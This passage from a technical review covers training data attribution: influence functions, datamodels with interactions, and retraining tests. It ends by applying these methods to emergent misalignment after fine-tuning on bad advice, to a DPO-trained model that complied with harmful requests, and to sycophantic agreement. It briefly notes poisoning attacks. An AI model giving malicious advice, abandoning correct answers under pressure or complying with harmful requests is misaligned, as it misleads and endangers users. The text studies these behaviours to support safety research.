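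Errors also grow when a model has many parameters compared with its number of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples in this setting, even in logistic regression. Their rescaled version takes little more computation and was significantly more accurate on a range of real datasets. They also designed simple poisoning attacks that ordinary influence functions would miss but the rescaled ones would detect.

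Fine-tuning often fits this description, since developers may adjust millions of parameters on a few thousand examples. But rescaling may not remove the error caused by interactions. In the ten-number example, the exact scores for single removals sum to only 2.78, although the group effect is 5.

### Errors in the derivative and errors from interaction

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H can be inverted. Neither usually holds for a language model, and with a billion parameters H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore approximate H and add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping, so that the inverse exists.

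EK-FAC, a common approximation of curvature, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. TracIn adds up the similarity between the training example's gradient and the target's gradient at several checkpoints, without using curvature. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection and corrects for curvature in the smaller space.

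These shortcuts can change what the scores estimate. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that practical influence functions may not estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, attribute part of the gap between the two to the adjustments that make the curvature matrix invertible.

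Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether three gradient-based methods give high ranks to the training sentences that show a grammatical pattern or state a fact the model has learned. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without those sentences, and tested the methods only on cases where the model learned the pattern or fact with the sentences but not without them.

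The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property itself, and the number that lacked it varied with the setting. The test requires a property that individual examples have, so it does not cover behaviours that arise only from combinations of examples. The scores may be less reliable for those behaviours.

A poor prediction for a group can come from a wrong derivative or from interactions that even a correct derivative leaves out. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) helps separate these causes. It differentiates through the whole training process to get an almost exact derivative of the final model's output with respect to each example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random parts of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted outputs with the actual ones.

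With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was close to 1 for MAGIC and below 0.4 for older methods, so most of the older methods' error at this size must have come from their derivatives. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate with 20% removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature in the data weights, meaning that the output no longer changes linearly as examples lose weight. A more precise derivative would not reduce that part of the error.

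Accurate predictions for random removals do not guarantee accurate predictions for a chosen group. If a dataset contains ten copies of the lock instructions, removing a random 20% of the data takes out all ten only about once in ten million trials. In nearly every trial, at least one copy remains and the behaviour is unchanged. A method that gives all ten copies a score of zero would therefore pass this test and still miss the effect of removing the whole group.

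### Adding an interaction term

Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line estimate of the parameter shift but allow the target f to curve. If u_G is the sum of uᵢ over the group and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f, their estimate for a removal is

(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ u_G + (1/2n²) u_Gᵀ H_f u_G.

The first part is the usual sum of influences. The second is the interaction term, which splits into contributions from pairs of examples:

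u_Gᵀ H_f u_G = Σ_{a,b∈G} κ(a, b), with κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b.

Suppose f is a loss, so lower values are better. If κ is positive for two different examples, removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so they are redundant. If κ is negative, removing both raises the loss by less than that sum, so they are complementary. When examples are added instead of removed, the first part of the estimate changes sign but the interaction term does not, so a positive κ means that adding both examples helps less than their separate effects suggest.

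For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b)⟨x_a, x_b⟩_M,

where y is an example's label (0 or 1), σ is the probability that the model gives to label 1, and the last factor measures how similar the two inputs are. Suppose that two similar inputs both have a σ of 0.7. If both labels are 1, the first two factors are −0.3 and −0.3, and their product is +0.09. If one label is 0, the factors are −0.3 and 0.7, and the product is −0.21. Similar examples from the same class are therefore redundant, while similar examples from different classes are complementary because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies. Heo and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks and found the same pattern in three image classifiers.

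The interaction term corrects only one of the two straight-line approximations. If f is the average of the ten numbers, it has no curvature, so the interaction term is zero and the estimate is still half the true value. If f is ½θ², the squared loss on a new number 0, removing the five zeros raises f by 37.5. The summed influences give 12.5, and the interaction term adds only 3.1 because it uses the same underestimated parameter shift. Removing half of a dataset is extreme, and the correction should work better for groups that move the parameters only a little.

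Heo and colleagues tested it on groups of that kind. They used six combinations of a dataset and a small model, ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. For each combination, they built 50 groups, each containing a random example and the examples the model treated as most similar to it. Most groups had 400 examples, less than 1% of the image datasets. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the change in test loss.

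The interaction term gave the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, improving on ordinary influence functions by up to 0.67. TracIn and TRAK did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Adding Basu and colleagues' second-order term to ordinary influence functions gave unstable results.

A second experiment used the method to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, each selection method picked 5% for each of seven tasks. The table gives the average test score over the seven tasks and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

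| Selection method | Average score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |
| Random choice | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Additive influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |

Selecting examples by additive influence did worse than selecting them at random. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, it had selected examples from only a few classes, since the top-ranked examples tend to resemble one another. The interaction term penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen. Including it took little extra time, about 50 seconds per task after 31 GPU-hours of shared computation.

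The result shows that the term is useful for choosing data, but not that the estimated effects are accurate for a large model. A rule that simply spreads the selection over different kinds of examples might give a similar gain. Heo and colleagues tested their predictions against retraining only on small models, and did not retrain Llama without particular groups to check them there.

### Measuring lost information

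*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a group as a whole instead of summing the scores of its members. The score is the rise in uncertainty about the model's output for a given query when the group is missing from the training data. To calculate it, the researchers replace the network with a simpler statistical model built from its gradients. Each of two identical documents has a low score on its own, because the other provides the same information, but the pair can have a high score.

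Finding the best group by this measure is impractical, so they use a related score, the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. This score always has diminishing returns, so a search that adds one example at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. The selected groups tend to be diverse, since a second copy of an example adds little.

The main drawback for safety claims is that the score has no sign. In the form the researchers use, it depends on the inputs but not the labels, so an example that taught the behaviour can score as highly as one that discouraged it. An investigator could use the method to find documents that matter for a query, but would need another test to learn whether those documents encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

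### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers might run several attribution methods and trust the examples that all of them rank highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examined how often 12 methods agree on seven language models with up to eight billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model or overlapping words.

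Methods of the same kind produced moderately similar rankings of the training documents, but rankings from methods of different kinds had little similarity. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within a kind, this often worked even where the rank correlation was weak, which they interpret as agreement on the relative importance of documents. The result could also reflect disagreement, because their test fits a separate slope for each query and the slope can be negative. A method that exactly reverses the other's order therefore counts as a perfect predictor. In attribution, a reversed order could mean that one method scores a document as causing the behaviour and the other scores it as suppressing the behaviour.

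The comparison does not include retraining, so it cannot show which methods are right. Agreement between methods that use the same gradients from the same checkpoint is weak evidence, because their errors are not independent. For example, if ten redundant documents each have a gradient close to zero, every additive method based on those gradients will give them low scores. Agreement between a gradient-based method and one based on word overlap is more informative, although they may agree only because both favour documents that resemble the query.

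Schoenegger and Roth warn that when methods disagree, someone could try several and report the one that supports a preferred claim. Choosing the method before looking at the results, or reporting all of the results, makes this harder.

Retraining can settle a disagreement between attribution methods. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on books and used four methods to find the 20, 50 or 100 passages most responsible for a generated sentence. They then retrained the model without each method's selection and measured how much the loss on the sentence rose. The increase varied by method and was largest for their own. They tested only four sentences, so this is weak evidence about which method is best in general, but the same comparison would work for any particular attribution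 claim.

### Signs that a gradient estimate has failed

Several warning signs are visible before any retraining, and each suggests a different check.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The group contains near-copies, and few similar examples remain outside it | The sum is too small for a removal | Treat the whole cluster as one training unit |
| The behaviour is strong, but every score is close to zero | Many redundant causes | Train on small random subsets of the suspected source |
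| The predicted score after a removal is below 0% or above 100% | The straight line extends too far | Measure the effect of smaller removals |
| Removing the top few examples and recalculating changes the ranking of the rest | Interactions among the top examples | Use an adaptive search |
| The ranking changes with the damping constant or the checkpoint | An unreliable derivative | Compare with a small change in weight |
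| Methods of different kinds select different examples | At least one method is not estimating the intended effect | Retrain without each selection |

An investigator can use a few training runs to find out which kind of error is present. The first test is to reduce the group's weight slightly, say by a tenth, and retrain with the same random choices to limit noise. If the change differs clearly from a tenth of the effect predicted for removing the whole group, the derivative is probably wrong. The second test is to retrain without the group. If the prediction was right for the small reduction but wrong for the full removal, the response is nonlinear, and interactions within the group are the likely reason. If only one test is possible, removing the whole group is the better choice because it measures the claimed effect directly.

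## Estimating effects by retraining on random subsets

Gradient methods extrapolate from one trained model. An investigator who can afford dozens or hundreds of training runs can instead observe how the behaviour changes across many training sets. There are usually far too many possible sets to try them all, so the investigator trains on a random sample of them and fits a datamodel, a function that predicts the behaviour score from the list of included units. The procedure has six steps:

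1. Divide the data under study into d training units and keep all other data fixed.
2. Draw random subsets, including each unit independently with probability p.
3. Train a model on each subset with the same procedure.
4. Measure the behaviour score of each model.
5. Fit a function that predicts the score from the included units.
6. Compare its predictions with the scores of subsets that played no part in the fit.

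### Linear datamodels

The simplest choice is a linear datamodel, which gives every unit a fixed weight:

v̂(S) = θ₀ + Σ_{i∈S} θᵢ.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted such functions to image classifiers, with each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures as a unit. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data, taking 17 seconds to train each one. For each test picture, they measured the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. They fitted the weights with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test pictures, because measuring another outcome requires no new training.

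On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removing 10 to 1,280 chosen pictures from the full dataset, with a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of the test pictures studied, removing fewer than 40 training pictures was enough to cause a wrong answer, whereas the estimate from the best alternative method was more than 600.

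Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that if each unit enters the training subset independently with probability p, the best-fitting weight θᵢ is the marginal effect of adding unit i, averaged over subsets drawn this way. Penalties such as the lasso's pull θᵢ towards zero.

For the two lock pairs at p = 1/2, the best linear fits are:

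| Training set | Redundant pair: score | Redundant pair: prediction | Complementary pair: score | Complementary pair: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither document | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| One document | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both documents | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Every weight is 0.4, and the fits differ only in the intercept θ₀, which is 0.2 for the redundant pair and −0.2 for the complementary pair. A ranking of documents by weight leaves out the intercept, so it does not show whether the documents are two copies of the instructions or two halves. The weights sum to the correct group effect of 0.8, but only for two documents at this sampling rate. With ten copies of the instructions, they sum to about 0.016.

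### How the inclusion rate affects what the data can show

An interaction affects the fit only if the sample contains training sets in which it matters. For ten redundant copies, these are the sets that lack all ten, which make up 35% of the sample at an inclusion rate of 0.1 but only one set in 1,024 at a rate of 0.5. For ten complementary parts, they are the sets that contain all ten, which make up 35% of the sample at a rate of 0.9 but only one set in ten billion at a rate of 0.1.

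The rate also affects how good a linear fit looks. For two documents, the fit's mean squared error is γ²p²(1 − p)², where γ is the interaction. At p = 0.9, the fit explains 95% of the variance for the complementary pair but only 18% for the redundant pair. At p = 0.1, the two figures are reversed. A close linear fit at a single rate is therefore weak evidence against interactions.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) derives how the weights shift with p when the interactions are mainly between pairs. Comparing the weights of linear datamodels fitted at two values of p therefore takes little compute and gives a first check for interactions. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to subsets containing between 10% and 75% of the data, and the datamodels for each subset size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better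 than others.

Lin and colleagues combine subsets sampled at several inclusion rates p in one regression. They code a unit as proportional to 1/p if it is in the subset and to −1/(1 − p) if it is not, which makes each regression weight proportional to the unit's average marginal effect, with all rates counted equally. Mixing rates covers more of the relevant training sets, but averaging over rates can again hide whether two documents are redundant or complementary.

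### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers also use random subsets to evaluate attribution methods that involve no retraining. They retrain the model on each subset and record its output on a test question, then add up the method's scores for the examples in that subset. The method's linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these outputs and sums across the subsets, averaged over many test questions. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a typical set-up with 100 subsets, each containing half of the data.

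With only one training run per subset, random variation between runs lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the target as the expected output over runs and derives a correction for the noise. A low LDS can result from poor attributions or noisy outputs, so evaluators should report how many runs they averaged.

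A method with a high LDS can still be wrong in several ways. The LDS depends only on ranks, so a method that predicts every effect at a tenth of its true size can still score 1. It also barely tests predictions about groups that random subsets rarely remove together, such as all ten copies of a document. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, rejects the LDS for a similar reason. Attributes such as eyeglasses can appear in over half of the training pictures, and the model's behaviour changes sharply only after enough of those pictures are removed.

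Heidari and colleagues give an example in which the LDS fails even though the attribution scores are exact. It has the same structure as the earlier case with two copies of each half of the lock instructions. Each document has a Shapley value of 0.2, so the values of any two documents sum to 0.4, whether or not the pair produces the behaviour. The LDS is undefined because these predictions are all the same. A datamodel that includes interactions could predict every score correctly, but the LDS tests only the sums of individual values. In one of their experiments, the rank correlation with the results of retraining was 0.74 for a nonlinear datamodel's own predictions and 0.39 for the sums of its Shapley values.

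### Estimating what a linear datamodel must miss

An investigator can find out how much a linear datamodel would miss before fitting one. Saunshi and colleagues use harmonic analysis, which splits the behaviour score into uncorrelated parts: a constant, a part for each unit, a part for each pair, and so on. Let B_k be the mean square of all the parts that involve exactly k units. A linear datamodel can reproduce only the constant and the single-unit parts, so the lowest mean squared error it can reach is

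B₂ + B₃ + … + B_d.

To estimate this sum, draw a random subset S and make a second subset S′ from it. For each unit, keep its status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise draw it again at rate p. Then train a model on each subset and multiply the two scores. The average product is

h(ρ) = E[v(S)v(S′)] = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + … + B_dρᵈ.

At ρ = 1 the two subsets are identical, and h(1) is the sum of all the parts. Estimates of h at a few small values of ρ give B₀ and B₁, and subtracting these from h(1) leaves the linear error. For the redundant pair at p = 1/2, h(ρ) is 0.36 + 0.08ρ + 0.04ρ², so the linear error is 0.04, a third of the score's total variance of 0.12.

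The number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of units, whereas fitting a linear datamodel can take a number of runs proportional to the number of units. At ρ = 1, the two scores should come from separately trained models, because squaring one model's score would add the variance between runs to h(1), which would look like an interaction.

Saunshi and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 test pictures and found that for almost half of them the error was below 10% of h(1). However, h(1) includes B₀, the square of the average score, so a large B₀ can make the error look small. The linear error is 8% of h(1) for the redundant pair and 25% for the complementary pair, although a linear fit leaves a third of the variance unexplained in both. Dividing by h(1) − B₀ avoids this problem. The choice of denominator may also partly explain why they found that linear fits were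 best for pictures that models classified with large average margins.

The scale of the behaviour score matters too. Saunshi and colleagues show that if the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as the number of relevant examples grows, the effect of removing a group can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. On a log-odds scale, the same curve becomes a straight line and the interaction disappears. Ilyas and colleagues used margins, which are close to log-odds, and this may be one reason their linear datamodels worked so well. Changing the scale doesn't help with exact duplicates, because the second copy adds nothing on any scale.

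### Datamodels with interactions

Any behaviour score can be written exactly as

v(z) = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is in the training set and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over single units, pairs, triples and so on. With 24 units, the full expansion has about 16.8 million coefficients. Stopping at pairs leaves 301 (one constant, 24 single-unit terms and 276 pairs), and including triples brings the total to 2,325. A pairwise datamodel fits both lock pairs exactly but cannot represent a behaviour that appears only when three documents are present together.

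A kernel surrogate predicts the score of a new subset from the scores of observed subsets, giving more weight to those that differ from it in fewer units, so researchers don't have to choose terms in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a linear surrogate with a kernel one, the prediction error fell from 4.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.6 to 1.5 on modular arithmetic. The method works well if similar training sets usually have similar scores. This assumption can fail near a threshold, where adding one document changes the score completely.

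Heidari and colleagues assume a different kind of simplicity. They distinguish the interaction degree of a behaviour, which is the largest number of units in any term of the expansion, from its tensor rank. One version, the CP rank, is the smallest number R of products needed to write the score as

v(z) = Σ_{r=1}^{R} Π_{j=1}^{d} (a_{rj} + b_{rj}zⱼ).

Suppose that a question requires four facts, each in a different document, and that the model answers correctly only if it has trained on all four. The score is then z₁z₂z₃z₄, which has an interaction degree of four but a rank of one. Redundancy can be just as compact. With ten copies of the lock instructions, the score is

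0.8 − 0.8(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z₁₀),

which has degree ten and rank two. The expansion would need 1,024 coefficients, while two products of ten factors need only 40 numbers.

Their tensor network datamodels fit low-rank functions without limiting the degree. One version uses the sum of products above. The other, a tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each unit, and is most compact when interchangeable units are adjacent.

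### Tests on reasoning and factual fine-tuning

The main test used a task that required chaining three relations, with 24 groups of training data. For each type of question, the groups taught two of the relations, with three interchangeable groups per relation, and data present in every run taught the third. Heidari and colleagues drew subsets at p = 1/2, trained a transformer from scratch on each, and measured the log probability of the correct answer.

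The table shows their results. Always guessing the average score would give a prediction error of 1. The last column gives the typical error, in natural-log units, when the datamodel predicts the effect of removing all three groups that teach one relation.

| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Error for group removal, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
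| Pairwise | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

With 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, the tensor train's error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. The gain was smaller when whole groups were removed, which is closer to what an attribution claim is about. The tensor train's error of 1.40 means its predicted change in the probability of a correct answer is typically wrong by a factor of about four, compared with about 15 for the linear datamodel.

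The researchers built this task to have low rank, and they offered the fitting procedure an ordering based on which groups taught which relation. An investigator with unfamiliar data would not have that information. A third type of tensor network did worse than the linear datamodel on the same data. Better prediction did not always lead to better choices of groups. Each datamodel was fitted to 1,024 subsets and used to pick the best three groups for each of ten types of question. The tensor train found a complete set for eight types, and the kernel found one for all ten.

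In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on documents that associate sports with types of music. Ten groups of four documents each were optional, and 80 other documents were always included. The researchers ran 96 fine-tunes covering 88 different subsets. On held-out subsets, the linear datamodel had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.579, and the tensor network had 0.668. The pairwise datamodel did slightly worse than the linear one, perhaps because 88 subsets are few for its 56 coefficients. The tensor network's improvement over the linear datamodel is about the same size as the spread between different splits of the data, which was 0.048 for the linear datamodel and 0.084 for the tensor network. Since all the splits reused the same fine-tunes, this spread does not show how the result would vary with new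 training runs.

The transformers in the reasoning task had eight layers and roughly six million parameters, and each trained for only 1,000 steps. The fine-tuning experiment used a much larger model but at most 120 documents. These results show that high-order interactions can be learned from few subsets when they have a compact structure. They do not show whether behaviours in large-scale pretraining have such a structure.

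### Saving training runs

Dividing the training data into fewer, larger units is the most reliable way to reduce the number of retraining runs, though it doesn't show how effects differ within each unit. Other methods keep the units small but make stronger assumptions.

Lin and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that only a few units have a large average marginal effect. If k of N units matter, the lasso can find their effects with a number of runs proportional to k log N. This approach suits a search for a few poisoned sources, but not the bad-advice dataset of Paulo and colleagues, where thousands of examples could substitute for one another.

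Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the retraining by approximating the output of each subset's model from gradients at one pretrained model. This assumes that the output changes almost linearly with the parameters. In their tests, the approximation's average relative error ranged from 0.4% to 2.4%. The linearity assumption is more plausible for a short fine-tuning run than for pretraining, and an investigator can check it by retraining on a few subsets.

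*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) replaces retraining with steering operators. Each operator is a small learned change to the outputs of a fixed model, calculated from the model's internal activations. *STRIDE* fits each operator to improve predictions on the texts in one subset while leaving predictions on other texts almost unchanged, which is meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. For a new question, it applies every operator, records how much each one changes the loss, and uses sparse recovery to estimate the influence of individual examples. In its largest setting, it recovered scores for 11.4 million examples from 1,000 subsets.

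STRIDE achieved an LDS between 0.16 and 0.18 on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and took about ten hours on the largest. These correlations are weak, though higher than those of any method it was compared with. STRIDE also assumes that influences are sparse and additive, and one of its training objectives pushes the operators' effects towards additivity. It can help choose documents to test, but the absence of interactions in its output is not evidence that the documents act independently.

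### A four-arm test for one suspected interaction

An investigator who suspects that two groups of data, A and B, interact can test this without a datamodel, using four kinds of training run: one with neither group, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. For example, A might be a set of bad career advice and B a set of bad medical advice.

| Arm | Data added to the fixed background | Average rate of hostile answers |
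|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither A nor B | 2% |
| 2 | A only | 30% |
| 3 | B only | 28% |
| 4 | A and B | 34% |

The interaction contrast is

γ̂ = v̄(A and B) − v̄(A) − v̄(B) + v̄(neither),

where each v̄ is the average over the models in that arm. Here it is 34 − 30 − 28 + 2 = −22 percentage points, so A and B are largely redundant. Removing A from the full set lowers the rate by only six points, and removing both lowers it by 32.

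If each arm has n independently trained models and the scores have standard deviations s₁ to s₄, the standard error of the contrast is

√[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)/n].

With a standard deviation of five points in every arm and 12 models per arm, the standard error of the estimated interaction is 2.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −28 to −16. Detecting an interaction of five points with 80% probability would require about 32 models per arm. Estimating an interaction takes four times as many runs in total as comparing two training sets with the same standard error.

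Before training, the investigator should fix the following:

- **The data in each arm.** Keep the number of training steps constant, and decide whether neutral text will replace a missing group.
- **The random seeds.** Using the same n seeds in every arm may reduce noise. The standard error then comes from calculating the contrast separately for each seed, taking the standard deviation of these contrasts and dividing by √n.
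- **The scale.** If the rate is 1% with neither group, 10% with either and 50% with both, the contrast is +31 points. Yet each group multiplies the odds of a hostile answer by roughly ten, so there is almost no interaction in log-odds. For a decision about deleting data, the rate is usually the relevant scale.
- **The pair to test.** If the pair came from a datamodel, the test needs new training runs. Among the 276 pairs of 24 units, about 14 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none of them interacted.

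The investigator should remove any other likely source of the behaviour from the background or assign it to one of the two groups, because a source left in the background can mask the interaction between them. Suppose A and B are two of ten copies of the lock instructions. If the other eight stay in the background, all four arms score 0.8 and the contrast is zero, even though A and B are perfect substitutes.

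## Checking claims about misalignment learned in fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case for attribution because researchers know which data to suspect and can retrain on them many times. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code began to give malicious advice on other subjects and argue for enslaving humans. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on good answers about the same subjects. The bad content therefore caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning as such. Identifying which of the bad examples matter is much harder.

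### Filtering bad career advice

The most detailed evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues, who fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on their 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored every example with influence functions. A judge's grade has no gradient, so they sampled answers to each test question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was from the average for that question. Good and bad answers then count with opposite signs, so features they share, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

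Next they removed 20% of the examples, 1,180 in all, and retrained. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without looking at the fine-tuned model.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
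| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

In one of the most influential examples, a digital strategist asks about courses and is told to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience is advised to take a beginners' course. Highly influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Selecting data by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

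### What the filtering results identify

Removing examples at random barely changed the rate of the behaviour. If the examples had contributed equally and additively, the rate would have fallen by nine points, so the behaviour was saturated. Training on a random 5% of the examples, which took only about 18 steps, produced the full rate.

The experiment directly measures the group effects of the removed sets, so it supports the claim that removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowers the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, averaged over training runs. This drop does not show that these examples cause a ninth of the misalignment. Training on the most influential tenth alone produced about 20 points more misalignment than training on a random tenth. Removing the influential examples has a small effect because the remaining examples can produce most of the behaviour on their own.

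The least influential fifth is stranger. Removing it raised the rate by almost ten points, so its group effect in the full dataset is about −10. Yet low-influence examples are not harmless, since a model trained only on the lowest 5% still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Let r be the rise in misalignment from training on the least influential fifth alone. The interaction contrast from the four-arm test is then

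45 − 55 − r = −(10 + r).

Because r is positive, this fifth and the rest of the data interact by more than about ten points. The same bad advice raises misalignment on its own but lowers it when the other bad advice is present. Perhaps the milder examples make the model less likely to give the extreme answers it learns from the others, but nobody has tested this. The models in these arms also trained for different numbers of steps, which may explain part of the difference.

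This calculation shows that two large groups of examples interact, but not which examples are responsible. It also doesn't give any single example's share, which would require retraining without that example, probably hundreds of times. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge both limits, writing that they have no true value for any one example's effect and that influence functions cannot reveal interactions between types of examples.

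### How precise a misalignment rate is

If each model's 440 answers to the 44 test questions were independent, the standard error of a 45% rate would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 440) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a five-point drop between one filtered and one unfiltered model could easily be chance. With twelve models per condition, the standard error of the difference would fall to about one point, if the sampling of answers were the only source of noise.

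Training runs also differ from one another. If the true rates of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of a twelve-model average is √((5² + 2.4²)/12), or about 1.6 points. This assumes twelve independent runs, but Paulo and colleagues combined four random initialisations with three data orders. If all the variation between runs came from the initialisation, they would have only four independent draws, and the error would be about 2.6 points.

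Testing every run on the same questions adds an error that more training runs cannot reduce. Some questions, such as how to put out burning oil, draw harmful advice far more often than others, such as which fictional AI the model admires. If the rates for individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of 44 questions adds a standard error of 30/√44, or 4.5 points, to any claim about questions in general.

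Comparing two conditions on the same questions removes much of this error. The remaining error depends on how much the filter's effect varies between questions. If the effect had a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, the remaining error would be about 2.3 points, nearly half the five-point drop. This error does not affect claims about these 44 questions alone.

The kind of question matters as well as the number. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on misaligned examples from three subjects and four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. Some prompts also left more room than others for an answer that was both coherent and harmful. A test that consists mostly of requests for advice may therefore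 exaggerate how broadly training on bad advice misaligns a model. Consistent with this, the career-advice models gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety, which are the most likely to ask for advice.

### Finding a concentrated cause

In *Concept Influence*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues used datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. Their method estimates each example's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil", instead of its influence on a particular answer. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the trait in every setting, and did so more reliably than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions.

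A faster version compares each example's activations with the direction and uses no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time the full version took, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mathematical mistakes, which have little visible connection to evil.

On such mixtures, a method can succeed just by telling the two halves apart. Selecting the top 10–20% also discards most of the benign examples, so part of the resulting rise in "evil" may come from their absence. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test with half good and half bad career advice. WildGuard separated the halves better than influence scores did, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917, but filtering by influence changed misalignment slightly more. A method that recognises bad examples may therefore not predict which of them matter, and only retraining can test whether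 it does.

Deliberately mixed datasets are also easier test cases than the datasets developers use. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a behaviour that nobody planted. It arose in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

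Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between the new answers and the old refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched this average.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. A gradient-based ranking and a language model judge produced smaller reductions, although both did better at the smallest number of removals. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels reduced harmful answers by 78%, though this also trains the model to refuse. Dropping everything written by four of the 20 models that generated the data reduced harmful answers by 84%.

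The study included random removals and 120 test prompts that were not used for the ranking, so it gives good evidence that a fairly small part of this dataset had a large effect as a group.

### When the behaviour is spread over the data

The same method failed on sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 1,000 factual questions and following each correct answer with one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Filtering out as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 DPO training pairs did not lower the rate.

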